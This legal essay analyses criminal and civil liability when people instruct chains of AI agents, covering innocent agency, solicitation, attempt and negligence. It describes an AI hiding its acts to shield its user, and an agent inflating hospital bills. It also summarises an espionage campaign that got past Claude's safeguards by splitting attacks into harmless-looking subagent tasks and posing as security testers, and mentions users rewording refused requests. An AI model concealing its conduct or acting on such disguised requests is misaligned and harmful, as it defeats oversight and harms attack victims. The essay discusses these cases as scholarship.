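Under section 2.06(2)(a) of the *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for state criminal codes, a defendant is accountable for causing "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in criminal conduct. A court that reads "person" literally could not apply this provision to a subagent. The federal statute, 18 USC 2(b), covers anyone who wilfully "causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if "directly performed by him or another". It does not require an intermediary person, so the prosecutor does not have to show that the subagent is one. This matters because the general federal definition of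 "person", as Mukherjee and Chang note, lists individuals and various kinds of organisation but not machines.

The Model Penal Code covers more states of mind than the federal statute, 18 USC 2(b). Under the Code, a defendant needs only the state of mind that the offence itself requires, which for some offences is recklessness. The federal statute requires wilfulness. A user who typed "I don't care how" and recklessly set off a crime might therefore have the state of mind required by section 2.06(2)(a) of the Code but escape liability because a subagent is not a "person". Under the federal statute, the use of a subagent would not prevent liability, but recklessness might not be enough.

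A prosecutor can often avoid the question by charging the user with committing the crime directly, using software as a tool. Courts have treated animals similarly, as in a Massachusetts case cited by Powell where the judges accepted that a dog could be a dangerous weapon in an armed robbery. A manager who orders the login through any number of agents also seems to commit the basic offence under England's Computer Misuse Act, which requires only making a computer perform a function with the necessary state of mind.

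Sometimes the innocent agent at the end of a chain is human. Krook describes a user who bypasses an AI agent's safeguards and has it prepare a terrorist attack. The agent hires five people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find the location of a sports event and buy tickets. Each job is lawful, and none of the five knows about the others. The word "person" causes less trouble here because people did the physical work, but the prosecutor still has to prove what the user intended.

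The main limit on innocent agency is that the person at the top of the chain must have the guilty mind. The rule therefore cannot apply to the manager who typed "public sources only" and meant it.

### Judging an agent by its conduct

The law could also treat software as capable of committing wrongs by judging its conduct instead of its state of mind. Negligence law already judges people in roughly this way, by comparing their conduct with that of a reasonable person. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that the same standard gives developers a useful target when they test models. Kolt would hold an agent to a higher standard in fields where it is more capable.

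A court could use the same standard to decide whether a subagent had actual authority. It would ask how a reasonable agent would have understood the message the subagent received, so it would not have to decide whether software believes anything.

Wrongs that require intention are more difficult. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), written for the law firm Jones Walker, summarises a Stanford white paper in which Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose a functional test. Gervais and Nay point out that courts have always inferred intention from conduct, and that they attribute it even to companies, which have no minds. A court could therefore infer intention from an AI system's conduct and hold a human or company responsible, rather than the AI.

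They suggest five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- how far the system departed from what a human had directed
- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles
- whether its designers built it to win people's trust
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- whether it worked in a high-risk setting or with vulnerable people

The subagent with the leaked password scores highly on departing from its directions, at least if the manager typed "public sources only", and on persistence, since it continued past a login page. But some of the other factors, such as whether anyone can explain the program's behaviour or whether its users are children, have little to do with intention. A program that nobody can explain, or that children use, may give a court reason to hold its developer or deployer to a stricter standard, and the court could do that openly.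 Lee and colleagues note that the five factors are not yet elements of any recognised legal test.

Mukherjee and Chang take a more cautious approach, which would treat a system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intention, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. A court would use these as evidence about the developers, deployers and users whose choices shaped the system, without finding that the system itself had done wrong. In a delegation chain, the court might ask who set up an orchestrator that failed to pass on limits in its messages.

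A court can use an objective standard to find that an agent behaved badly, but no more than that. To hold the manager liable, the court also needs a rule that treats bad behaviour by software as a legal wrong and connects it to the manager. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks that vicarious liability cannot make that connection in English law, so either a higher court would have to disagree or Parliament would have to legislate.

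Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues would go further and give AI agents legal duties of their own. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates their proposal, under which developers would design agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the user. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that agency law developed on the assumption that agents have "an independent obligation to follow the law". Without that obligation, a principal could profit from an agent's work while others bear the harm. If a legislature gave subagents such a duty, the login would breach it, and derivative accountability could be based on that breach.

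A duty to follow the law would not cover every harm. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that agents could comply with every existing law and still do a lot of damage, because lawmakers did not write those laws for systems of superhuman speed and scale. The subagents that together overload the rival's website are a modest example, since none of them breaks a rule.

Giving AI agents legal personality would be a more drastic step. Powell favours it, and also describes a workaround by the law professor Shawn Bayern, in which software controls a limited liability company that has no human members. The company would be a legal person, though a state legislature could close the loophole at any time. Krook objects that punishing AI agents would be futile. If a court bans one copy of an agent, its user can open a new chat, and if the court bans the whole model, it also punishes copies that did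 nothing wrong. This is a good argument against prosecuting software, but a weaker one against a derivative rule, which uses the agent's wrong only as a basis for holding liable a person who can pay.

### Duties that survive delegation

A non-delegable duty is the defendant's own, so the defendant can be liable for breaching it even if there is no wrongdoer further down the chain. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce added a discussion of these duties to its final statement, with examples such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce concludes that a party with such a duty is likely to be liable if AI causes the harm the duty was meant to prevent, even if the party was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

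Suppose an NHS trust, which runs public hospitals in England, uses an orchestrator to prepare treatment plans. The orchestrator has one subagent summarise the patient's history and another choose a drug. The summary leaves out an allergy, and the drug injures the patient. Whittaker explains that the trust can't escape liability by blaming the company that developed the software. The number of agents shouldn't matter either, because the trust owed its duty directly to the patient.

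A court would still need a standard of care, since a hospital doesn't guarantee that every treatment will succeed. But the court can compare the treatment with what a competent hospital would have provided, without asking whether a subagent was careless. This avoids the problem of legal personality more neatly than any attempt to find fault in software.

But few relationships create non-delegable duties. The sales manager has taken on no special responsibility for the rival's dealer portal. Most people whom an AI agent might harm, such as the owner of a hacked website or the subject of a false news story, are strangers to whoever gave the instruction. A legislature could create new non-delegable duties for people who deploy agents, but it would have to decide who could benefit from them.

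### Taking away the excuse of autonomy

California took a more modest step in October 2025 when it enacted AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. The law bars civil defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Few defendants seem to have tried this argument. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, found no example of the argument succeeding. The best-known attempt came from Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterward. The airline described the chatbot as a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars.

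AB 316 creates no new liability. The plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim, as the committee emphasised. The law as passed expressly allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. Technology and business groups had feared that courts would read the ban as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved.

In the price-list case, AB 316 would stop the manager from using the subagent's autonomy as a defence. The manager could still argue, on much the same facts, that nobody could have foreseen the login. If the orchestrator belonged to another company and had dropped the words "public sources only", the manager could also blame that company. AB 316 removes a bad defence but does not fill the gap in vicarious liability, so the rival would still have to show either that the manager was careless or that some other rule made the manager liable.

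### Several people behind one agent

Even if software could do wrong, it isn't obvious whose agent it would be. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, says that agency law treats each link in a human chain as a relationship between one principal and one agent. But an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer that built the agent, and the user. The paper cites tests of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. If a shopping agent does this, the user has given the instruction but someone else has influenced the choice.

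In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Christina Lee (2025) calls the developers "shadow principals". They persistently and extensively influence an agent that is supposed to be acting for the user, but their influence is incomplete and mostly hidden. Existing categories do not describe them well. Under section 3.16 of the Restatement, coprincipals appoint an agent together for the same transaction, whereas a developer usually knows nothing about the transaction. An agent can serve people with competing interests if they consent, but a user can hardly consent to influence that nobody has disclosed. Lee would adapt agency law to deal with developers rather than abandon it.

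This is a serious problem for a rule that makes the instructing person solely responsible. If the subagent used the password because of a fault in its training, the manager seems a poor choice of defendant. The rival may also have a claim against the developer. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that developers or deployers would be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. That liability would ordinarily rest on the developer's or deployer's own negligence, so it is standalone.

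Cheong and colleagues also object that liability cannot deter software, which has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. Human employees can be deterred because they remain personally liable for their torts and may lose their jobs. But derivative accountability has never depended only on deterring the person who did the harm. An employer pays even when the employee has no money, and the prospect of paying encourages employers to choose and train staff carefully. With AI agents, liability can deter only the people and companies around them, so the rule is less effective than it is for employees but still useful.

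In *Law-Following AI 4* (2022), posted under the name Cullen, O'Keefe questions whether a derivative rule is worthwhile. In O'Keefe's example, an AI agent that wants to benefit its user tries to avoid making the user liable, which it could do either by obeying the law or by hiding what it had done. To predict the user's liability, the agent must already be able to work out whether an act is illegal. O'Keefe concludes that requiring the agent to obey the law directly would be simpler and would also remove the reward for concealment.

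The argument is persuasive as advice to people who design agents. An agent that refuses to use a leaked password protects the rival better than one that weighs the chance of a lawsuit. But when an agent breaks the law, the injured party still needs somebody to sue, and a design requirement does not identify that person. The two approaches can also work together, because users who must pay for their agents' illegal acts have a reason to buy agents that obey the law. O'Keefe accepts that giving principals an incentive to constrain their agents may be important but doubts that it will be enough.

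### Krook's twenty outcomes

Krook tried to measure the gap in criminal law by asking, in five scenarios, whether each of four parties would be liable: the user, the AI agent, the developer, and a human whom the agent hires for physical tasks. In the first scenario, a user asks an agent to "make me lots of money" and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The table summarizes his answers.

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired human |
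|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful request, but the agent commits a crime | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| User orders a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users instruct the agent together | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Agents direct other agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

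Krook reports that a party is clearly liable in 1 of the 20 outcomes, liable under certain conditions in 10, and not liable in 9. He does not explain how he classified the developers whose liability was "unlikely" or "very unlikely". His totals work if the two "unlikely" answers count as conditional and the one "very unlikely" answer counts as not liable.

These figures make the gap look wider than it is. Five of the nine "not liable" outcomes are for the AI agent, which cannot be liable in any scenario. Excluding the agent leaves 15 outcomes, of which 1 is clear, 10 are conditional and 4 are "not liable". One of those 4 is for a user whom nobody can identify, which is a problem of evidence more than of law, as it is with any unidentified offender. The count also gives every scenario the same weight, although users probably make lawful requests far more often than they order crimes.

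The pyramid scheme is a better argument for reform than the totals. If the hired humans know nothing, then under Krook's analysis nobody is guilty, even though a crime took place. The manager who typed "public sources only" is in the same position as the user in the pyramid scheme example. This is a gap in the law only if someone deserved punishment. A user who had no reason to expect a crime arguably did not, although the victims may still deserve compensation from someone.

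Krook describes a user who orders a crime as an accessory or a conspirator. Neither label fits well if only software carried out the order, because accessory liability normally requires an offence by someone else and conspiracy requires an agreement with another person. Innocent agency, or a charge of committing the crime directly, would also hold the user liable, and on a firmer basis.

Krook then considers an agent that goes beyond the crime its user ordered. If the agent commits a larger crime of the same kind, he would hold the user liable for having foreseen it as a "possible" outcome, citing *Chan Wing-siu v The Queen* (1985). The UK Supreme Court disapproved that test in *Jogee*. The single "yes" in the table still holds, because that user intended the crime. But if a user orders an agent to copy one file and foresees that it might wipe the whole server, that foresight alone does not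 make the user guilty of the larger crime.

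## When the instruction itself is the offence

If the sales manager orders an agent to log in with the leaked password and the agent refuses, neither derivative accountability nor innocent agency applies, because the agent has done nothing that could be attributed to the manager. Criminal law covers such cases with inchoate offences, which are crimes that are complete before the intended harm occurs, such as attempted murder. Asking someone else to commit a crime can also be an inchoate offence, even if that person refuses.

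Punishing people this early lets the police step in before anyone is hurt. It also reflects a judgement that the person is dangerous. A Senate report quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Overview of Solicitation* called anyone who makes a serious effort to induce violence "a clearly dangerous person", whether or not the violence follows.

The official commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Criminal Solicitation* begins with an old argument that solicitation should not be a crime at all. The usual reason is that a request does nothing until another human being freely decides to act on it. This is less persuasive for an AI agent that carries out whatever it receives, because no other person's conscience or fear of prison protects the victim, and the order leads more directly to the harm. But an agent whose developer has trained it to refuse criminal orders may be a better safeguard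 than most human accomplices.

### Asking "another person"

Under section 5.02 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a person is guilty of solicitation if they command, encourage or request "another person" to engage in specific conduct that would be a crime, an attempt at one or complicity in one, and their purpose is to promote or facilitate the crime. The message doesn't have to arrive, as long as the sender did something designed to communicate it. The Code influenced thirty-four state codes enacted between 1962 and 1983, according to its foreword.

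Justia's *Solicitation to commit a crime of violence* (2021) reproduces the federal statute, 18 USC 373, which is much narrower. It applies only to felonies that involve physical force against people or property, and the circumstances must strongly corroborate the defendant's intent. The maximum prison term is generally half that of the solicited crime. Since the price-list login involves no force, section 373 would not apply even if the manager had asked a human to do it.

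Both provisions require the defendant to have approached "another person", as do New York's solicitation statute and the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction on section 373. The Code defines "person" to include human beings and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations. The word "conduct" is also a problem, because the Code defines it in terms of acts and omissions, and an act is "a bodily movement", which a subagent cannot make.

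Under section 5.04 of the Code, it does not matter that the person solicited is irresponsible or immune from prosecution, and section 373 has a similar rule for people who lack the necessary state of mind. But these rules only remove the need for that person to be guilty. A subagent is not a person at all, and US courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

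The difficulty disappears if the plan includes a human. A user who tells an agent to hire someone to burn down a warehouse is soliciting whoever the agent hires. Under section 5.02, the user would be guilty even if the agent never posted the job.

### Attempt as the substitute

A prosecutor can avoid the need for a second "person" by charging an attempt, which requires only one. On this view, the manager is trying to commit the crime personally, using the chain of agents.

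Section 5.01(1) of the Code describes three kinds of attempt:

- Under paragraph (a), the defendant purposely does something that would be the crime if the circumstances were as the defendant believes them to be.
- Under paragraph (b), which covers crimes that include a result, the defendant acts with the purpose of causing that result, or in the belief that it will follow, "without further conduct on his part".
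- Under paragraph (c), the defendant still has more to do but has taken a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime.

Paragraph (b) suits delegation unusually well. A user who orders an agent to wipe a rival's server, and plans to do nothing more, has already completed their part. The work left for the orchestrator and its subagents doesn't matter, because only the defendant's own further conduct counts. The prosecutor also doesn't have to show that the user's conduct "strongly" corroborates a criminal purpose, which the Code requires for a substantial step.

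But a court might regard a login as conduct rather than a result, in which case paragraph (b) would not apply. It also wouldn't apply if the user expected to take a further step. Many people set their agents to ask permission before risky actions, so a manager might expect to click "approve" before the login.

The prosecutor would then rely on the substantial-step test. The Code lists conduct that a judge may not hold legally insufficient if it strongly corroborates the defendant's purpose, including "soliciting an innocent agent" to carry out part of the crime. It is doubtful that software can be an innocent agent, but the list is not exhaustive. An explicit order to use a stolen password, typed into an agent that can reach the dealer portal, is strong evidence of purpose.

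English law draws the line between preparation and attempt later than the Model Penal Code does. Under the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, the defendant must intend to commit the offence and do something "more than merely preparatory" to committing it. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man had been in a school's toilets and left behind a bag containing a knife, rope and masking tape. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had not yet approached any pupil. Under the Model Penal Code, lying in wait or carrying such equipment can be a substantial step.

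This difference matters most when a user has prepared an agent but not started it. Suppose the manager writes a plan for getting into the dealer portal, gives the agent the password and schedules the task for Monday. The task will start only if the manager confirms it. An American jury could call that a substantial step, while an English court might well call it preparation. Once the manager confirms, the manager has nothing left to do, and the order is probably more than merely preparatory.

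For this crime, English prosecutors may not need to charge attempt. The Computer Misuse Act's basic offence lies in making a computer perform a function, and that computer doesn't have to be the rival's. A computer performs a function even when an AI agent refuses an order, so the Act, read literally, makes the manager guilty of the full offence as soon as the model processes the message. A court might hesitate to go that far.

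### Encouraging crime in England

In 2008, England replaced its offence of incitement with three offences in the *Serious Crime Act 2007*. All three require an act capable of encouraging or assisting crime. Under section 44, the defendant must intend to encourage or assist the offence. Under section 45, the defendant need only believe that the offence will happen and that the act will encourage or assist it. Section 46 covers a defendant who believes that one or more of several offences will happen but doesn't know which.

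The defendant can be guilty even if nobody commits the anticipated offence, and generally faces the same maximum penalty as for that offence. Baker (2016) says in *Conceptualizing Inchoate Complicity* that the core difference from accomplice law is that this liability is personal rather than derivative.

These sections never mention "another person". They do require "the commission of an offence", which software cannot commit, but section 47 makes this easier to prove. The prosecutor only has to show that the defendant intended or believed that someone or something would do an act amounting to the offence. If the offence requires a guilty mind, the prosecutor can prove any one of three things:

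- the defendant believed that the actor would have the guilty mind
- the defendant was reckless about whether the actor would have it
- the defendant would have had it if the defendant had done the act personally

The third possibility covers unwitting actors. The manager who ordered the login knew the access was unauthorised and would have been guilty if they had logged in themselves, so the subagent's lack of a guilty mind doesn't matter.

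A court would still have to accept that a login by software can amount to an offence that only a person can commit. It might also doubt whether anyone can "encourage" a program. "Assisting" is easier to establish, because giving an agent a password helps it to log in. Parliament presumably had unwitting humans in mind, so a court could decide either way. If software can be encouraged, an order would easily count as encouragement. Krook cites *R v Giannetto* (1997), where the court thought it would be enough for a husband to say "oh goody" on hearing that someone planned to kill his wife.

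Section 56 may also help prosecutors when work is delegated through a chain. If the evidence shows that the defendant must have committed either the anticipated offence or the offence of encouraging it, a court can convict them of encouraging it without deciding which offence they committed. A prosecutor would not have to prove whether the manager hacked the portal through software or merely encouraged the hacking.

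### "I don't care how"

The vaguer instruction is much harder to prosecute. It isn't solicitation under the Code because it doesn't request any specific conduct. It is an attempt only if the manager intended the login or, under paragraph (b), believed that it would result. A manager who saw only a risk that the agents would break in is not guilty of attempt in either country.

Sections 45 and 46 of the English Act come closer. Section 46 describes the state of mind of a manager who is sure that the agents will break some law to get the prices, perhaps by hacking the portal or deceiving a dealer's staff, but does not know which. Section 49(7) also makes it sufficient to believe that the offence will happen "if certain conditions are met". The Act therefore covers a manager who is sure that the agents will use the password if public sources fail, at least if software's acts count, but not one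 who thinks only that they might. Baker considers the lack of an offence for reckless participation the main shortfall of the 2007 Act and proposes a separate, less serious offence to fill the gap.

US accomplice law is no harsher on indifference. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, contrasts two prosecutions of companies whose customers broke the law. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. The government dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge expressed doubts that it could prove intent. Employees of Backpage, an advertising website, edited prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two of the company's officers pleaded guilty, and juries convicted others.

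A manager who types "I don't care how" and leaves looks more like FedEx, while one who studies each refusal and rewords the request until the agent complies looks more like Backpage. These cases involved help for human offenders, so they only suggest how a court might infer intention from a user's behaviour.

Deliberately avoiding the truth, which lawyers call wilful blindness, can count as knowledge. Under section 2.02(7) of the Code, people know a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. A manager who sees the password on the forum, guesses that it is stolen and takes care not to check therefore counts as knowing that it is stolen. But this rule concerns existing facts, and when the manager types "I don't care how", the login has not happened yet. People know that their conduct will cause a future result only if they are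 aware that the result is "practically certain".

That changes if the manager gives the same instruction every week. Suppose the lists arrive each Monday marked "dealers only", and the manager never opens the execution log. The manager is now avoiding an existing fact, namely how the agents get the lists. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (King, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) quotes a warning that complex systems provide "a great incentive for human agents to avoid finding out" what the systems do. The doctrine of wilful blindness reduces that incentive only for people who already suspect something.

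A law-firm article on Mondaq gives the example of a struggling hospital that programs an agent to maximise its receipts without breaking the law. After several months, the agent begins inflating the bills it sends to the government. No human has knowingly committed fraud or asked for it. An inchoate offence would not help the prosecutor, because the hospital's instruction was lawful.

### Refusals, impossible crimes and second thoughts

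The manager has done enough for an attempt even if the agent refuses the order to use the password. Repeating the order makes the case stronger. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Strongly Corroborative Circumstances* lists repeated requests as a sign of serious intent in solicitation cases, and a court could infer the same intent from a user who keeps rewording an order.

Impossibility is no defence in either country. Suppose the rival had posted the password itself so that anyone could see its prices. The login would have been lawful, but the manager believed it was not, and under both the Model Penal Code and the English Act, courts judge the manager on the facts as the manager believed them to be. The same rule applies if the password had expired.

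Section 5.05(2) of the Code makes some allowance for hopeless plans. If the conduct is so unlikely to lead to a crime that neither it nor the defendant is a public danger, the court must treat it as a less serious crime and, in extreme cases, may dismiss the charge. This might help a teenager who orders a chatbot with no internet connection to break into a bank, but probably not a user who gives the same order to a capable agent that happens to refuse.

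Adding a condition to the instruction doesn't usually help the defendant. Under section 2.02(6) of the Model Penal Code, a conditional purpose still counts unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent. A manager who types "try public sources first, and use the password only if they don't have the list" therefore still has the purpose. "Use the password only if the rival agrees" would be innocent, because the rival's consent removes the harm.

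The Model Penal Code provides a defence for a manager who gives the order but then stops the agents in time, if the change of heart was complete and voluntary. The defence does not cover a crime that has already happened, so in a delegation chain the manager would have to make sure that the subagents had stopped as well as the orchestrator. Giving up because the agent unexpectedly refused would not normally be voluntary, because the Code excludes people who stop when the crime turns out to be harder than they thought. The renunciation is also not complete if the manager is only waiting for a model that will carry out the order.

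England is stricter. Baker points out that people who assist a crime remain liable under the 2007 Act even if they later prevent it. A manager who stopped the agents could still ask for a lighter sentence, but the rule gives people less reason to stop an agent once they have set it going.

### When the orchestrator changes the words

The orchestrator's rewording matters less for inchoate offences than for derivative accountability, because a court looks at what the manager typed and intended. If the manager orders the login and the orchestrator rewords this as "find the current dealer price list", the manager has still attempted the crime, even if the subagent never learns of the password.

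If the subagent causes some other harm, the manager's responsibility for the completed crime depends on how far the result differs from the plan. Under section 2.03 of the Code, the difference doesn't matter if the only change is that the harm falls on another person or another person's property. Otherwise, the harm must be of the same kind as the defendant intended and must not be too remote or accidental. A user who orders an agent to wipe one company's files may be guilty if a garbled message leads the subagent to wipe another company's files instead. If the message leads it to shut down a hospital's power supply, the user probably isn't guilty of causing that harm intentionally, though whether the user was reckless or negligent is a separate question.

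The manager who typed "public sources only" and meant it has committed no inchoate offence, whatever the orchestrator did with those words.

### Thirty targets and a handful of intrusions

A real campaign shows how much it can matter to punish the instruction itself. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, to spy on large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few.

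Human operators chose the targets of the hacking campaigns, but AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. According to Anthropic's full report, these included approving the move from surveying a target to attacking it, and deciding what data to take.

The operators' system split the attacks into tasks for subagents, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for genuine security firms that were testing defences. This makes it hard to find that any one subagent did wrong, even if a court treats software as though it were human. A human technician given one of these tasks and the cover story might well have been innocent. Under a standalone rule, the same facts count against the operators, because people with permission to test a system don't usually need to lie about it.

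The table shows how each design applies to targets at different stages. The entries for targets the agents never entered are based on the assumption that no separate offence, such as damaging a computer, took place.

| What happened to the target | Derivative accountability | Standalone accountability |
|---|---|---|
| The agents got in | Reaches the operators if a court attributes the agents' acts to them | Reaches the operators |
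| The operators approved an attack, but it failed | Has no intrusion to attribute and no subagent with criminal intent | Reaches the operators for attempt |
| The agents surveyed the target, but the operators never approved an attack | Has no intrusion to attribute | Probably reaches the operators under the Model Penal Code, less clearly under the English test for attempt |
| The operators thought about the target but gave no instruction | Does not apply | Does not apply |

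Most of the roughly thirty targets belong in the second or third row, although Anthropic does not say how many belong in each. A derivative rule that requires a completed intrusion would therefore miss most of the campaign. Paragraph (b) of the Code's attempt provision would not suit the early stages, because the operators expected to give further approvals. However, the Code lists surveying the place where one plans to commit a crime as a possible substantial step. In England, the Computer Misuse Act's broad wording could make even a failed attack a completed offence.

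Some of the operators' failures happened because Claude reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Since impossibility is no defence, an operator who approved the use of those login details still attempted an intrusion.

The operators' location need not prevent a charge. Section 52 of the Serious Crime Act applies to people anywhere in the world who know or believe that the anticipated act might take place at least partly in England or Wales. The Model Penal Code also allows a state to prosecute someone elsewhere for attempting to commit a crime in that state. But a court still has to get hold of the defendants, and a government that sponsors hackers is unlikely to hand them over.

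### Private thoughts, research and fiction

Typing an instruction to an AI agent is an act, so punishing it is consistent with the official note to section 2.01 of the Code, which rules out liability for "mere thoughts". Solicitation, too, has always consisted of words. Critics may still object that the offence punishes people for words, or even thoughts, because people tell chatbots things they would never do, and a prompt can be closer to a diary entry than a command.

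The law can distinguish an order from an expression of anger. Typing "I could kill my boss" isn't a request, but someone who tells an agent with a bank account to hire a killer has started a process that could lead to a death. That person has no more claim to privacy than if they had sent the message to a human. It would be harder to justify punishing a user who gives the same order to a chatbot they know can only talk, because no crime can come directly from that conversation and the user doesn't believe one will.

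Researchers have a stronger complaint, because they have to give an agent criminal orders to find out whether it refuses them. Novelists may also ask an agent to describe a burglary in detail. Neither group usually intends or expects a crime, so most would not be liable under the existing offences. If a company has allowed researchers to test its own system, their access is authorised, so they are not encouraging a computer-misuse offence.

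Section 50 of the Serious Crime Act adds a defence for people who acted reasonably. The court considers the seriousness of the anticipated offence and any purpose or authority the defendant claims. But the defendant has to prove the defence, which could worry a researcher who has tested a model without written permission. A court would not simply accept a claim of "research", since the operators in the espionage campaign also claimed to be testing defences.

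Vague prompts raise a problem of fair warning. The Justice Committee's *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* (2013) called the English offences "tortuous", repeating a criticism by the Court of Appeal. But that court had held in 2011 that section 46 was not too vague to satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights, according to the LCCSA's *R v (1) Omar Sadique (2) Zakir Hussain* (2011), a note from a London solicitors' association. Even a clear offence can apply badly to an unclear prompt. If "get me those prices" could mean several things, the prosecutor should have to prove what the user meant, and doubts should favour the user.

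### Drafting an offence of instruction

The closest law to an instruction offence already in force is an English one on fake intimate images. Under section 66F of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added, a person commits an offence by intentionally requesting the creation of such an image of another adult, "either in general or specific terms", if the adult does not consent to the request and the person does not reasonably believe that they do. The offence came into force on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws.

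Section 66F defines the offence by the request and doesn't specify who or what must receive it. This avoids the "another person" problem, and a user who asks an image generator for a fake nude seems to be covered even if the generator refuses. The drafters could use such broad language because the offence concerns one kind of image that is nearly always harmful without consent. A general ban on requesting "anything unlawful" would be much less clear.

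In the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, Parliament also made it an offence to make or adapt child sexual abuse image generators. The Act's section on *Purported intimate image generators* covers people who make or supply tools for faking intimate images of adults. These provisions apply to whoever provides the tool, so they do not cover the instructions that users later give it. Neither Parliament nor the US Congress appears to have enacted a general offence of instructing an AI system to commit a crime.

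Krook proposes intent-based offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. The operators in the espionage campaign would be obvious defendants. But such offences could also cover safety researchers, who bypass safeguards as part of their work, and would miss criminals who use models without safeguards. The user's purpose is therefore a better basis for an offence than the bypassing of safeguards.

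A general offence could combine parts of the existing laws:

1. A person would commit the offence by instructing an AI system to do something, or to get another system or a person to do it, that would be a crime if the person giving the instruction did it.
2. The person would have to intend the criminal act, including any result the crime requires, and have whatever further state of mind that crime requires. A conditional intention would count unless the condition removed the harm.
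3. The system would have to be able to act on the instruction beyond producing text in a conversation, or the person would have to believe that it could.
4. It would not matter if the system refused, failed, reworded the instruction or divided it among subagents.
5. Genuine testing and timely, voluntary withdrawal would be defences. Once a defendant had produced some evidence of either, the prosecutor would have to disprove it.

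The first provision borrows the English Act's treatment of unwitting actors and removes the need for "another person". The third would exclude most fiction and private talk. It would also exclude requests for text that is itself criminal, such as a fraudulent letter, so other offences would still have to cover those. Courts could impose up to the maximum sentence for the intended crime, as they can under the 2007 Act, but the Model Penal Code's exception for hopeless plans is worth copying. A court should not convict someone of both the instruction and the crime it produced.

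The hardest choice for a legislature is whether to require intention. Requiring only belief would extend the offence to a manager who typed "I don't care how" and was sure that a break-in would follow. Requiring only recklessness would cover many more people, including some who gave an ordinary business instruction and knew that agents occasionally break rules. A prison sentence seems excessive for most of them. A civil claim for carelessness would usually be a better remedy against a user who foresaw a risk and did too little about it. Such a claim would also involve someone who had actually suffered harm, which is not the case when an agent refuses an order.

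## When a lawful instruction is careless or unsupervised

A person who gives AI agents a lawful task and wants nothing illegal to happen can still be at fault for resulting harm, for example because the task was too vague or the agents had access they didn't need. Standalone accountability covers such failures mainly through negligence. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a loss of a kind the law compensates.

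### Careless orders, permissions and supervision

Under section 7.05 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a principal is liable for harm caused by the principal's own negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" an agent. A program isn't an agent in the Restatement's sense, so a court would have to apply this section by analogy. Section 213 of the older *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958) suits software better because it covers people who are negligent in giving "improper or ambiguous orders", or in using "improper persons or instrumentalities" for risky work.

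The sales manager who wants a rival's dealer prices could be careless in several ways. The manager might type "public sources only" into the conversation instead of putting it in a standing file, so that the limit reaches the subagents only if the orchestrator passes it on. The manager might also pick an agent with a record of ignoring limits, or let every subagent fill in login forms, though reading public websites doesn't require it. If the rival complains about a strange login and the manager never opens the execution log, the next login will be hard to excuse.

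Permissions are probably the most important of these in a long chain. A subagent that cannot submit a password cannot log in, even if the orchestrator garbles its instructions. Someone also chooses how much freedom an agent has, according to *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The paper records the views of a working group of more than 20 members of the country's legal community.

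In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of care as a formula. A defendant who skips a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose approving every login would cost the manager £20 of working time per search. If one search in a thousand leads to a break-in that costs the victim £50,000, the expected loss is £50, and skipping the approvals is negligent. If it happens in one search in ten thousand, the expected loss is £5, and skipping them is reasonable. Courts rarely do this calculation, and nobody has a reliable figure for P for AI agents.

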